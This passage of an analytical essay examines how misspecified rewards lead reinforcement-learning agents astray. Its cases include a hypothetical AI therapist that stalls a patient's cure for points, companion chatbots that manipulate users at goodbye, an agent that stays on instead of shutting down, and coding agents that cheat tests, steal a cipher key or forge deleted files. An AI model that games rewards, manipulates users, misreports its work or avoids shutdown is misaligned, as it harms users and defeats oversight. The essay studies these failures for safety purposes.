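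A run that inspected another shot at turn 30 and delivered equally good work later gets a credit of +1.11 for that turn. Training therefore favours finishing later, and at turn 31 the same comparison can arise again. With enough postponements, the run hits a limit. (These are invented figures. Zhao and colleagues do not report the scores of individual final turns.)

The one-step agent was safe because its reward was highest at the goal. Here the judge may score another useful look higher than finishing, just as an overseer in MONA may overrate rehearsal.

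### Withdrawing the process reward

Up to the 20th update, the third version in the table had the same process reward as the second. The weight λ then fell from 0.5 to 0.36 in one update, to 0.06 by the 25th and to zero by the 30th. The agent trained on the outcome alone for the last 20 updates.

This reduced the share of runs that hit a limit from 44.1 to 6.2 per cent and produced the best average score. The agent kept what it had learned from the process reward. It looked at 130 images per run, compared with 84 for the agent trained only on outcomes, and wrote longer reasoning than any other version. As with the gradually rising crash penalty that Knox and colleagues suggested for cars, training ends on the right reward, and the designer's extra guidance affects only how the agent reaches its final policy.

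When to fade the process reward matters, and Zhao and colleagues chose the timing after watching training go wrong with a fixed process reward. They could do this because they had a separate outcome score to compare with the process reward. A team without a reliable outcome score would have no such warning, and no sound reward left once the process reward had faded.

The benefit also depended on the task. On choosing, ordering and trimming shots, the fading version scored only slightly higher on average than the outcome-only version (0.568 versus 0.559). Almost all the gain came from sound and transitions, where the untrained model took 87 turns on average. Zhao and colleagues found that these long runs contained a more even mixture of good and bad turns than the shorter ones. An outcome reward gives every turn in a run the same credit, so the model has more trouble learning which ones to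 repeat when good and bad turns are evenly mixed.

### Paying for steps only when the result is right

Instead of fading the process reward out, one can withhold it unless the result is right. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, did this for models that judge other models' replies. Such a judge reads a question and two replies, writes a critique and picks the better reply. Its reward was

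- 0 for picking the wrong reply
- 1 for picking the right one
- 1 + λ for picking the right one with a critique that made largely the same points as a human's

Here λ is at most 1. With this rule, even a perfect critique earns nothing if the choice is missing or wrong.

The judge still learned to exploit the process reward. In long training runs it started to repeat the same critiques, which made its responses very long, raised its process reward and lowered its outcome reward. Wang and colleagues give no figures for this.

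Repeating points might earn the judge more reward because of how they measure similarity. Their measure combines the share of the human's points that the judge makes with the share of the judge's points that the human makes, and the judge gets a bonus only if the combined score exceeds 0.5. Suppose the human makes three points and the judge makes five, two of which match. The shares are 2/3 and 2/5, and the combined score is exactly 0.5, so the judge gets no bonus. If the judge makes each matching point three times and the scorer counts every copy, six of its nine points match, and the score rises to 0.67.

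An earlier version of the reward counted only the share of the human's points that the judge also made, and the judge learned to list as many criticisms as it could. Wang and colleagues dealt with the repetition by telling the scoring model to check for repeated arguments before comparing the critiques.

Withholding the reward helped only slightly in their tests. A 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 0.634 across seven benchmarks with this rule and 0.628 when critiques earned points even after a wrong choice. (The paper reports 0.648 instead of 0.634, but that average leaves out one of the seven benchmarks.) The main difference appeared late in training, when the judge without the rule stopped improving or got worse.

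In the earlier example, the same rule would give 0 points to forty steps without an answer, because the model would lose its 4 points for the steps. It would still give 4.9 points to a padded solution that ended in the right answer. Wang and colleagues' version also caps the bonus at λ however much the judge writes, which removes most of the incentive for padding as long as the scorer isn't fooled.

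### What process rewards add

Cheng and colleagues say that DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the reasoning model R1, classed process reward models as an unsuccessful attempt in its report on that model. The later experiments are more favourable. With the minimum rule, Cheng and colleagues reached the same accuracy in about 30 per cent of the updates that outcome rewards needed. These are the average scores on five mathematics tests, in per cent:

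| Model | Before training | Outcome only | Process only | Process, with a tenth of the answers checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

(The paper gives an average of 49.3 for the second model with process rewards only, but the five scores it reports average 48.3.) The scores come from the best version saved during each run, so a team using only process rewards would have to stop training before the model started saying "Thank you."

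The combination scored highest for all three models, but its 5-point lead with the second model comes mostly from one of the five tests, where it scored 82.5 per cent and both alternatives scored 60. On the other four tests it averaged 46.0 per cent, against 45.3 for outcome rewards.

Rahman and colleagues report a similar gain. Their best process reward model raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 34.5 to 47.4 per cent, while checking answers against the key raised it to 43.9. However, this reward used only the judge's final verdict on the solution. The judge examined every step before deciding, but the model being trained earned nothing for individual steps, so it could not gain by adding more of them. In the three-state model, this therefore counts as an outcome reward.

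Scoring each step separately did help when the scores were applied selectively. Correct steps gained credit only in solutions better than the group's average, and wrong steps lost credit only in worse ones. This version scored 44.0 per cent on three of the tests, against 41.1 for the verdict alone. Without a penalty on the number of steps, it also led to padding, because the judge overlooked more errors in long solutions.

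An outcome reward may also give a model more information about its steps than it seems to. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof by Sullivan and Koller that, under mild assumptions, the usual method of comparing several attempts at a problem contains a hidden process reward. If some of the attempts share opening lines, their average result estimates how promising that opening is. The opening needs no separate reward, and a model that stops there earns nothing.

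How much a process reward can add depends partly on how easily a model can get the right result by accident. Wang and colleagues found that models seldom reached a correct answer in mathematics through faulty reasoning. But a judge choosing between two replies will be right half the time by guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a flawed critique in 26 per cent of the cases where it chose correctly, and a smaller judge that other researchers had trained on outcomes did so in 44 per cent. An outcome reward counts those lucky guesses as successes. In Wang and colleagues' tests, adding a reward for good critiques raised a judge's average score from 0.616 to 0.634.

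## What happens when success ends the interaction?

A therapist who cures a patient loses the patient, and an agent that switches itself off when its work is done can't receive any more reward. If such a task also rewards steps towards the goal, reaching the goal ends those rewards. By contrast, a language model that stalls on one problem will still be given another.

### A therapist with no reason to finish

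Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. People with this disorder feel driven to repeat actions such as washing their hands or checking locks. In exposure therapy, the therapist brings up the thought that triggers the urge and asks the patient to resist the urge. At first she may have to resist for only a minute. The therapist then makes the exercises harder, for instance by asking her to resist for longer.

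Suppose developers train a reward model on people's choices between transcripts of professional therapy. A judge will probably prefer a session in which the patient holds out for a minute to one in which she gives in at once, because a minute is a step towards recovery. The usual method turns that preference into a reward for the minute itself. Because professionals lengthen the exercise when the patient is ready, the transcripts never show anyone doing the one-minute exercise for the fortieth time, so the reward model isn't trained to score that lower.

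Suppose the therapist earns 1 point for each session with a successful exercise and 50 points for a cure, after which the patient leaves. When the patient is one session away from being cured, curing her earns 50 points, but repeating the one-minute exercise earns more if it can continue for more than 50 sessions. That takes about a year with weekly sessions, but less than two months with an app that offers an exercise every day.

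If the therapist knew exactly when the patient would stop coming, it could earn even more. With 80 sessions left, it would earn the most by repeating the exercise 79 times and curing her in the last session, for 129 points. On a weekly schedule, the patient would recover more than a year late. A therapist that never cures her must be unable to predict the last session, just as a language model may run out of space before it answers.

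### Do patients stay, and does someone take their place?

If there is a fixed 1 in 100 chance after each exercise that the patient doesn't come back, she will do the exercise 100 times on average.

| Chance of leaving after each session | Average points from repeating the exercise | Points from curing her now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 200 | 50 |
| 1% | 100 | 50 |
| 2% | 50 | 50 |
| 5% | 20 | 50 |
| 10% | 10 | 50 |

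The therapist gains by putting off the cure only if the chance is below 2 per cent. It faces the same choice after every session, so if it delays once, it has the same reason to delay again.

Marklund and colleagues give no data on how long such patients would stay. A patient who sees no improvement has a reason to leave, but so does a patient who is frightened by the longer exposures. A therapist that never gets to those exposures would keep the frightened patient. The nearest comparison with any evidence is companion apps, which people use for friendship or romance. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) report in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* that many of these apps hold users for long sessions but lose many users in the long run. If therapy apps lose patients as easily, stalling would often score worse than curing the patient.

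The result also depends on what happens after a cure. A human therapist with a waiting list gives the free hour to the next patient. If a full course takes 12 sessions, the therapist earns 12 points for the sessions and 50 for the cure, or about 5.2 points a session, against 1 for stalling. Stalling would earn more only if the hour stayed empty for more than 50 sessions after the cure.

Software can treat any number of patients at once, so curing one patient doesn't free it to treat another. If training adds up points separately for each patient, treating new patients doesn't make up for the points lost when one is cured. An AI therapist therefore has a stronger incentive to prolong treatment than a person paid by the same rule.

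### Would the provider notice?

Marklund and colleagues accept that a well-intentioned provider would fix the fault on seeing it. One fix would be to give points only when the patient beats her own record, with 1 point for each extra minute. Going from one minute to sixty would then earn 59 points however many sessions it took, and repeating an exercise would earn nothing. They worry that the therapist would then find another step to repeat, which might be collecting diary entries if the reward model also gave points for those, and that the provider would have to write another fix.

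The provider first has to notice the fault, which would require measuring symptoms, because a stalling therapist would do very well on counts of sessions, completed exercises and returning patients. Even then, the average could hide the problem. By the figures in the table, a therapist that could tell patients apart would cure those with a 5 per cent chance of leaving and stall those with a 1 per cent chance. If nine patients in ten were in the first group, most would get proper treatment and only those least likely to leave would stay ill.

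An experiment on a different fault makes this kind of targeting plausible. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In the therapy dialogues, users said they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and some gave a thumbs-up if the chatbot encouraged them. The model had behaved well before this training, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage them. When only 2 per cent of users rewarded such replies, it learned to identify them from hints in their descriptions, such as being gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and continued to give everyone else sensible advice.

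Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not catch this. When 2 per cent of users were open to manipulation, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety data improved the test scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up three-quarters of the training set. Williams and colleagues also had another language model filter out harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but in a flight-booking task the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and started talking users out of their trips.

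These results are evidence about detection more than about stalling. Each therapy dialogue consisted of a single reply, so the model could not prolong the conversation, and it learned something closer to flattery than to treating a means as an end. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm. All the users were simulated, so it is an open question whether real patients show signs of loyalty clear enough for a therapist to exploit.

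### Chatbots that keep people talking

Some companies select chatbot replies that are likely to keep the user in the conversation. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early published case from Chai, an app on which people chat with invented characters. The researchers trained a reward model on Chai conversations to predict whether the user would write again. For each turn, the chatbot drafted four replies and sent the one with the highest score. The language model was not trained on the scores, so this was not reinforcement learning.

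They compared three reward models with a chatbot that had none, over thirty days and with new users in each group:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Irvine and colleagues describe day-30 retention as the measure companies often want to improve, and conversation length as a convenient stand-in for it. Selecting for length alone gave the longest conversations and the smallest gain in retention. Each retention figure is uncertain by about 4.5 percentage points, so the order of the last two rows could be due to chance.

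Meta has since described a much larger effort in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which covers 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement, measured by how regularly people use the characters and how much they use them when they do. In week-long trials, seven of the eight versions released after the launch improved on the previous version, by up to 8.8 per cent on the first measure and 19.4 per cent on the second.

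The chat model's main reward came from trained annotators, who compared replies and chose the more engaging one. Nie and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes, but they used it only to help choose examples for the chat model to imitate. In reinforcement learning they scored one reply at a time, after a fixed piece of conversation, so here too the model did not learn to prolong conversations by adding up rewards for continuing them. As with other chat models trained on single replies, it has no incentive to hold something back now to get more reward later, unless the annotators prefer replies that hold something back.

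Nie and colleagues attributed the failure of the one version that failed to a different problem, optimising too hard against an imperfect reward model. The reward model scored the new replies above the old ones 70.7 per cent of the time on conversations from real users, but only 43.7 per cent of the time on conversations from internal testers. People who used the characters used them 2.9 per cent less. The team now tries to keep the rate at which new replies outscore old ones below 65 per cent.

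Both companies want people to keep using the product, and their rewards follow that aim fairly closely, so neither case is conflation in the sense that matters for the therapist. A user who only wants entertainment may want the same thing, and there is no cure for the chatbot to avoid. A lonely user might be better off with fewer chats and more friends, but the problem then is that the company's goal differs from hers, and even a perfect method for separating the company's ends from its means would not help her.

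### What companion apps do at goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 1,200 conversations, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. The app replied with an emotional tactic to delay the exit in 37 per cent of cases. Some chatbots used guilt ("You're leaving already?"), while others hinted at something interesting they had yet to share.

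In experiments with 3,300 American adults, the manipulative replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or to answer back in anger, not because they were enjoying themselves.

A system rewarded for longer chats might well learn to behave like this. But De Freitas and colleagues recorded only what the apps wrote, not how their makers trained them. A chatbot could have picked up clingy goodbyes from novels and online role play, or a company could have asked for them in the chatbot's instructions. The behaviour fits the incentive, but the audit doesn't show that a reward produced it.

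If a reward did produce these tactics, the company may have made the therapist's mistake by its own standard. Some of the tactics that kept people chatting also made them more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it, particularly when the chatbot sounded needy or coercive. For a subscription business, longer chats are at most a means of keeping customers, and a reward for minutes could drive them away. However, De Freitas and colleagues measured what people said they would do, not how many cancelled.

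### An app that gives points for check-ins

A trial of an app called MiWaves contains a clearer case of paying for a means. The app tries to help people aged 18 to 25 use less cannabis. It asks them to check in twice a day, and after each check-in period a reinforcement learning algorithm decides whether to send a message with a suggestion, such as an activity that doesn't involve the drug. Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the reward for each decision:

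- 0 if the person does not use the app
- 1 if she browses it for more than ten seconds but skips the check-in
- 2 if she checks in but has not thought about or used any of the suggestions
- 3 if she checks in and has thought about or used one

They state the assumption behind this, which is that people who engage more with the app will use less cannabis. Engagement is therefore a means to the participants' goal, but the reward treats it as the end. The algorithm receives information about recent cannabis use when it makes a decision, but cannabis use doesn't affect the score. Someone who smokes every day and someone who has quit both earn the algorithm 3 points if they check in and say that they considered a suggestion.

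Three features of the trial keep the algorithm from prolonging a participant's cannabis use in order to keep her as a user. Each of the 122 participants was in the trial for 30 days, so a person who quit cannabis in the first week could go on checking in and earning points until the end. The algorithm also considers only how a message affects the next reward, and it can only send a message or stay silent, so it couldn't carry out such a strategy even if that scored well.

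An open-ended version with a more capable agent would look more like the therapist. The agent would get no further reward from a user who quit and deleted the app, but could get up to 6 points a day from one who kept struggling and checking in.

The reward can also be wrong in a milder way if what people like to do in the app is not what helps them. In *It felt more real* (2025), a study of the participants' experience, people found the check-ins useful but thought messages asking them to type something or follow a link were a burden. The designers plan to ask for less effort, which may be sensible for this app. But in exposure therapy the effort is the treatment, and a reward for engagement would tend to discourage it.

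*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024) notes that the trial could not show whether engagement reduces cannabis use, because everyone in it received the app. Nobody seems to have published a case of a therapy system that learned to delay a cure.

### Tutors who might not want the pupil to finish

A good tutor also becomes unnecessary in time, and the goals of a tutoring system are similarly hard to observe. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) describes an online practice system whose designers wanted to increase both knowledge and engagement. They could observe neither, so they based the reward on whether a student succeeded when she retried a question and how she performed in the rest of the session. A tutor can't increase this reward just by keeping her in the session, though it might by giving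 her easier questions.

*Beyond Direct Answering* (2026) comes closer to rewarding continuation. It trains a tutor for children to ask questions instead of giving answers. Part of the reward is for features of a reply, such as rhetorical questions, analogies and superlatives, that tended to precede a follow-up from the child in past conversations. A child's curiosity is a means to learning, and these features are only a rough sign of curiosity. If the reward were added up over a whole conversation, the tutor could gain by always asking another question. But the training compares several replies to the same message, so a longer conversation does not in itself score higher.

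A system can also account for engagement without making it a goal. *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education* (2026) describes a system that recommends what to study next, aiming for long-term learning while factoring in the chance that the learner stays engaged. It starts with the basics and raises the difficulty slowly, so that learners complete a 28-day course. In the therapist's case, this would mean using the chance that the patient leaves to decide how fast to lengthen the exposures, while rewarding only recovery, so an exercise that kept the patient but did not help her would get no reward.

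A designer can go further and reward only the learning. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trained tutors on how much a simulated student learned, and calls this objective right but insufficient. The result depended on the measure of learning, since a badly designed one can reward telling the student the answer. The reward also gave the tutors no reason to be encouraging or friendly. A designer who stops rewarding something because it seems to be only a means may remove something people wanted for its own sake.

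### An agent that should switch itself off

Marklund and colleagues' last example is an agent whose designer wants it to shut down. Steps towards shutdown are useful for that goal, so a reward that conflates means with ends also rewards those steps. The agent may stay on to keep receiving that reward.

They describe the case in words only. A small model shows that it needs one more assumption. Suppose the agent is either working, ready to switch off, or off. It takes one step to get ready and one more to switch off, and it can wait in either of the first two states. The true reward is 1 for every step it spends off and 0 otherwise. The best average is therefore 1 per step, and each step of delay costs 1, so the values are −2, −1 and 0. With a degree of conflation of 0.02, and with 0.04 added everywhere so that working earns nothing, the proxy is:

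| State | True reward | Value | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Ready to switch off | 0 | −1 | 0.02 |
| Off | 1 | 0 | 1.02 |

If the agent keeps earning 1.02 for every step it is off, it switches off as soon as it can. A higher degree of conflation would not change this, because being off always earns 1 more per step than being ready. The agent can stay at the terminal goal indefinitely, so the first of the two conditions for severe misalignment is not met.

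The danger appears if reward stops being counted at shutdown, as it naturally would in training that ends each run there. Switching off then earns 1.02 once, while waiting in the ready state earns 0.02 per step, which adds up to more than 1.02 after 51 steps. An agent that discounts future reward by less than about 2 per cent per step will wait forever.

The constant added to the proxy now matters as well. Without the extra 0.04, the ready state earns −0.02 per step, so the agent switches off at once to avoid further losses. As in the grid worlds that ended at a goal, choices between equally long clips don't determine this constant, so whether the agent shuts down could depend on arbitrary details of how the proxy was fitted.

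A designer could avoid the problem by penalizing the agent for every step it stays, or by continuing to reward it after it leaves. The second remedy would also work for the therapist. If the provider gave it 2 points for every week that a former patient stayed well, a weekly exercise worth 1 point would always earn it less. The provider would have to keep in touch with former patients, but this would also show whether the treatment had lasted.

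### Why the usual argument is different

The standard argument that agents will resist shutdown doesn't assume that they mistake means for ends. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version: some things raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Staying switched on is one of these things. Marklund and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary, "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead".

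An agent rewarded for fetching coffee may thus have a reason to stay on even if its reward specifies the task perfectly. In the shutdown example, a correct reward would give the agent no reason to stay on, because the designer only wants it to be off.

In Marklund and colleagues' example, the proxy rewards the agent for taking steps towards shutdown, not for surviving, and the agent stays on because it can't repeat those steps once it is off. Survival is therefore still a means for this agent, as it is for the agent fetching coffee, although Marklund and colleagues say that it treats self-preservation as an end in itself. Conflation explains how an agent could acquire a goal that it can pursue only while it is on, even though its designer wanted it to shut down. The usual argument for self-preservation then explains why the agent stays on.

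Thorstad accepts that survival or power may help with many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue them by any means. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The agent in the small model has no competing concerns like these. A real system might have them, and it would need a stronger motive to stop a person from switching it off than to leave its own switch alone. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that one has to establish where resistance to shutdown comes from, and how far it goes, before treating it as evidence of a threat to humanity.

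Some language models try to avoid shutdown in staged tests. These results are not evidence for this mechanism, because nothing suggests that the models' developers had rewarded them for steps towards being switched off.

The mechanism would matter for the proposal in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) to give an AI system the primary goal of being shut down and a useful task as its second goal. The designers would make shutdown hard to reach, so a system of ordinary ability would fall back on the task. A system far more capable than expected would shut itself down instead of doing something worse. Conitzer warns that it must not do so by destroying the world, or by first creating other powerful systems to keep it off. If its trainers had also rewarded it for getting closer to shutdown, a system able to shut itself down might stop just short of doing so, and the failsafe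 would fail in the case it was meant for.

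## Which reward failures have another cause?

An agent can earn plenty of reward and still fail at its task for reasons that have nothing to do with means and ends. Three questions help to pick out the cases that match the three-state model:

1. Does the rewarded thing help to bring about the goal?
2. Can the agent repeat it, or hold on to it, without reaching the goal?
3. Does finishing cost the agent more future proxy reward than it brings?

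Answering the third question requires numbers. In the band's world, with M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the band earns just under 20 points for a concert but gives up 16 further days of rehearsal. Those days are worth 12.4 points at a degree of conflation of 0.10 and 26.6 at 0.15, so the band performs in the first case but not in the second.

If the answer to the first question is no, the failure has another cause. In a failure of *measurement*, the reward depends on something that doesn't track the goal closely enough. In a failure of *generalisation*, a reward model that scored its training examples correctly scores new ones incorrectly. In *tampering*, the agent interferes with whatever produces the score.

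### A plane that stayed put and a submarine that stayed down

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river and scores points. They rewarded the agents for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and treated the game score as the true reward. This mostly worked, because a plane that survives longer also passes more checkpoints. But some agents exploited a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the game clock keeps running, so they collected the survival reward without moving forward.

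The answer to all three questions seems to be yes. Survival is a means to passing checkpoints, the bug lets the agent survive without passing any, and flying onward risks a crash that would end the reward. The same reward did little harm to agents that didn't find the bug, since they had to move forward to stay alive.

The failure in Seaquest, another Atari game, looks similar but has a different cause. The player's submarine shoots enemies, picks up divers and takes them to the surface. Ibarz and colleagues found that their agents never learned to surface. The agents could shoot for longer by staying down, and the extra shooting outweighed a small penalty for the end of the game. Comparisons between clips also did not show how much more a rescue was worth than shooting.

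Shooting is repeatable, and surfacing interrupts it, so it resembles endless rehearsal. However, shooting earns points in its own right and isn't a step towards rescuing divers. The reward model gave the wrong weights to two parts of the goal. The agent scored about 500 points, while the same learning algorithm trained on the game's own score reached 12,400. (That comparison is generous to the game's score, which the second agent saw at every step.)

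### A jump that just misses

The Private Eye agent that paced below a suspect's window sometimes jumped at him and missed. Marklund and colleagues treat the pacing as an example of conflation, but not the reward for almost catching him.

The distinction makes sense for a miss that is already over. The agent is back on the ground, no closer to the suspect than before, so the answer to the first question is no. The reward model was probably trained on similar pictures from just before a successful catch and extended their reward to the misses, which would be a failure of generalisation.

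In the middle of the jump, though, the agent may be about to catch him. The reward model's input covers only the last four steps of play, about a quarter of a second, which may not be enough to distinguish a jump that will succeed from one that won't. A reward at that moment would be for a promising position, which is conflation after all. The case remains ambiguous without a check of the predicted reward at each step of a failed jump.

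### Coding agents that cheat on tests

Programmers use tests to measure whether code works. A test is a small program that runs the code and compares its output with the right answer. An agent that rewrites the test so that it always passes is tampering. If the agent instead writes code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers, it is exploiting a weak measurement. Neither trick helps produce working code. The agent also submits its work only once, so it gains nothing by taking longer to finish.

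How often this happens depends heavily on the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in 0.7 per cent at a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR suggested that part of the gap might be because o3 could see the full scoring code in the research tasks. These figures cover several kinds of cheating, including finding a stored answer, so the rate for altered tests alone is lower.

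*Tmax* (2026) describes two more recent cases but gives no rate, because they come from a light check of one command-line agent. In one task, the agent was supposed to break a cipher by analysing its output. Instead, it imported the secret key from the cipher's code, noted that this was cheating, and submitted the solution anyway because the instructions didn't forbid it. In the other task, it accidentally deleted the financial documents it was meant to read, then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand.

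The agent altered no tests in either case, and both attempts scored 0. Reward hacking by definition requires a good score, so these were only attempts at it. The forged files come closer to tampering, because the agent was trying to fool the program that checked its work. The stolen key is a shortcut that a better check might or might not catch.

Conflation could also arise in coding if an agent earned a point whenever a failing test started to pass. The agent could break its own code and repair it for another point, much as the bicycle-riding agent could earn more reward by riding away from its goal and back. Taking a point away for each newly broken test would remove that incentive, but it wouldn't stop the agent from editing the tests.

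### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon found that it flattered them and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update after three days. Its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that its changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

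A thumbs-up is used to measure how helpful a reply was, but flattery can raise the rating without making the reply more useful. Rewarding flattery is therefore mainly a failure of measurement, made worse by giving the rating too much weight. It has little in common with the therapist who puts off the cure, because a flattering model doesn't need to withhold a useful answer to collect more praise later.

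This diagnosis can be disputed on two points. Some people want encouragement for its own sake, and for them a warm reply is part of the goal. Flattery also influences the person doing the measuring, so one could call it a mild form of tampering, though I would reserve that word for cases in which the agent changes how a judgement becomes a score.

### Agents that investigate their scorer

A hypothetical case is harder to classify. Suppose some agents taking a test of hacking ability break into another company's computers, mainly to understand how the test's scorer works rather than to steal the answers.

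Knowing how a scorer works can help an agent get a high score. An agent that seeks this knowledge for the sake of the score is treating a means as a means, and the problem is that it wants the score. On this reading, the break-in is a step towards exploiting a measurement or tampering with it.

Conflation could still have contributed if training had rewarded the agents for finding things out, as it rewarded the film-editing agent for inspecting shots. An agent trained that way might investigate a scorer even when doing so didn't improve its result. Knowing what the agents were after during the break-in wouldn't show which rewards had led them to pursue it, so the case would remain ambiguous.

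### The same pit for opposite reasons

These diagnoses all assume that the agent did what its reward favoured, but it may instead have learned badly. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) gives a teaching example in which these two causes are easy to confuse. An agent starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid and earns 10 points for reaching the opposite corner, eight steps away. It loses 0.1 points for each earlier step. The grid also has two pits, the nearer one four steps from the start. Falling into a pit ends the run and normally loses the agent 10 points, though students can change this penalty.

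With a discount factor of 0.95, the goal is worth 6.38 points at the start. If a pit pays R, going straight to it is worth

0.857 × R − 0.285

which exceeds 6.38 only if R is above 7.77. Jueng trained ten agents with a pit reward below this threshold and ten with one above it:

| Reward for the pit | Worth of going to the pit | Worth of going to the goal | Best policy | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
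| +5 | 4.0 | 6.4 | goal | pit, 10 times out of 10 |
| +20 | 16.9 | 6.4 | pit | pit, 10 times out of 10 |

At +20 the agents correctly maximise a wrong reward, but at +5 they do badly even by the reward they were given. They keep falling into the nearby pit, which ends the run before they can find the goal. Jueng admits having first mistaken the +5 case for reward hacking.

More exploration should help in the first row of the table but can't help in the second. With the normal pit penalty, even an agent that moved entirely at random during training learned the best route to the goal. Rewards don't affect where such an agent goes, so it would find the goal just as often if the pit were worth +5, and could learn that the goal is worth more than the pit.

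Nobody can calculate the best policy for a language model or a complicated game, but a partial check needs only one example of success. If a run that finishes the task earns more proxy reward than the run that stalls, the failure comes from training. In the band's world at a degree of 0.10, giving concerts earns more than rehearsing forever, so a band that got stuck rehearsing would have learned badly. At 0.15, rehearsing forever earns more, so the reward causes the failure.

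Ibarz and colleagues could have run such a check, since they had recordings of an expert who averaged about 33,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge. One could use the frozen reward model, with the agent's own discounting, to score both those recordings and the agent's behaviour on the ladder, then compare the results. Predicted reward rose during the agent's runs, which already suggests that the agent had found something its reward model scored highly.

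### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

General theories of Goodhart's law try to cover all these failures at once. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2019), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a proxy and a goal can come apart:

- *Regressional*: the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest score partly means choosing the luckiest. The band with the best single review is probably not the best band.
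- *Extremal*: the two go together over the ordinary range but not at the extremes.
- *Causal*: the two go together, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. A full car park is a sign of a popular concert, but parking the staff's cars there won't sell tickets.
- *Adversarial*: somebody with other aims exploits the proxy. A promoter who learns that the hall books bands by their reviews may start paying reviewers.

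Editing a test is a causal failure, because the test can then pass whether or not the code works. Endless rehearsal fits best as an extremal failure. Bands that always go on to perform rehearse on at most one day in 17, and among them, those that rehearse more also give more concerts, but the trapped band rehearses every day and gives no concerts.

The four kinds overlap with the three questions but don't replace them. "Extremal" means that the relationship breaks down somewhere. The three-state model lets us work out where, which depends on how long the agent can stay and how often it can finish.

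### Up to the best policy and down to the worst

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the law with a picture much like the triangle of the three-state model. Each policy is again a point and each reward a direction, but each point also represents how often the agent takes each action, so the shape is a solid with flat faces instead of a triangle.

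Training moves the point roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, both rise at first. When the point reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face, which still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

We can follow such a path through the band's triangle at a degree of conflation of 0.15, starting from an agent that chooses its actions by tossing a coin. (The figures are calculated here from the three-state model.)

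| Point on the path | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| First edge: always goes on from rehearsal | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Top corner: always moves | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Right corner: rehearses forever | 1.66 | −1 |

The training path reaches the best policy and then continues to the worst. The angle between the two rewards in this triangle is only about 7 degrees. Marklund and colleagues consider only where training ends, so their theorem doesn't cover the possibility that the agent behaves perfectly on the way.

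Karwowski and colleagues use their picture to work out when to stop. The designer first states the largest angle θ by which the proxy might differ from the true reward. Training should stop once

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's arrow)

because beyond that point some true reward within the angle θ would fall. In the band's triangle, the last stretch is only 2 per cent as steep as the first. With θ set to the actual 7 degrees, training has to continue only while the slope is at least 12 per cent of the steepest one, so it stops at the policy that always gives concerts. Any θ between about 1.2 and 34 degrees would give the same result.

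This result is encouraging, but it depends on knowing θ and measuring how the agent spends its time. If the designer thought θ was below 1 degree, training would continue to the worst policy. The rule is also cautious. In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, it prevented every decline but lost on average between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment.

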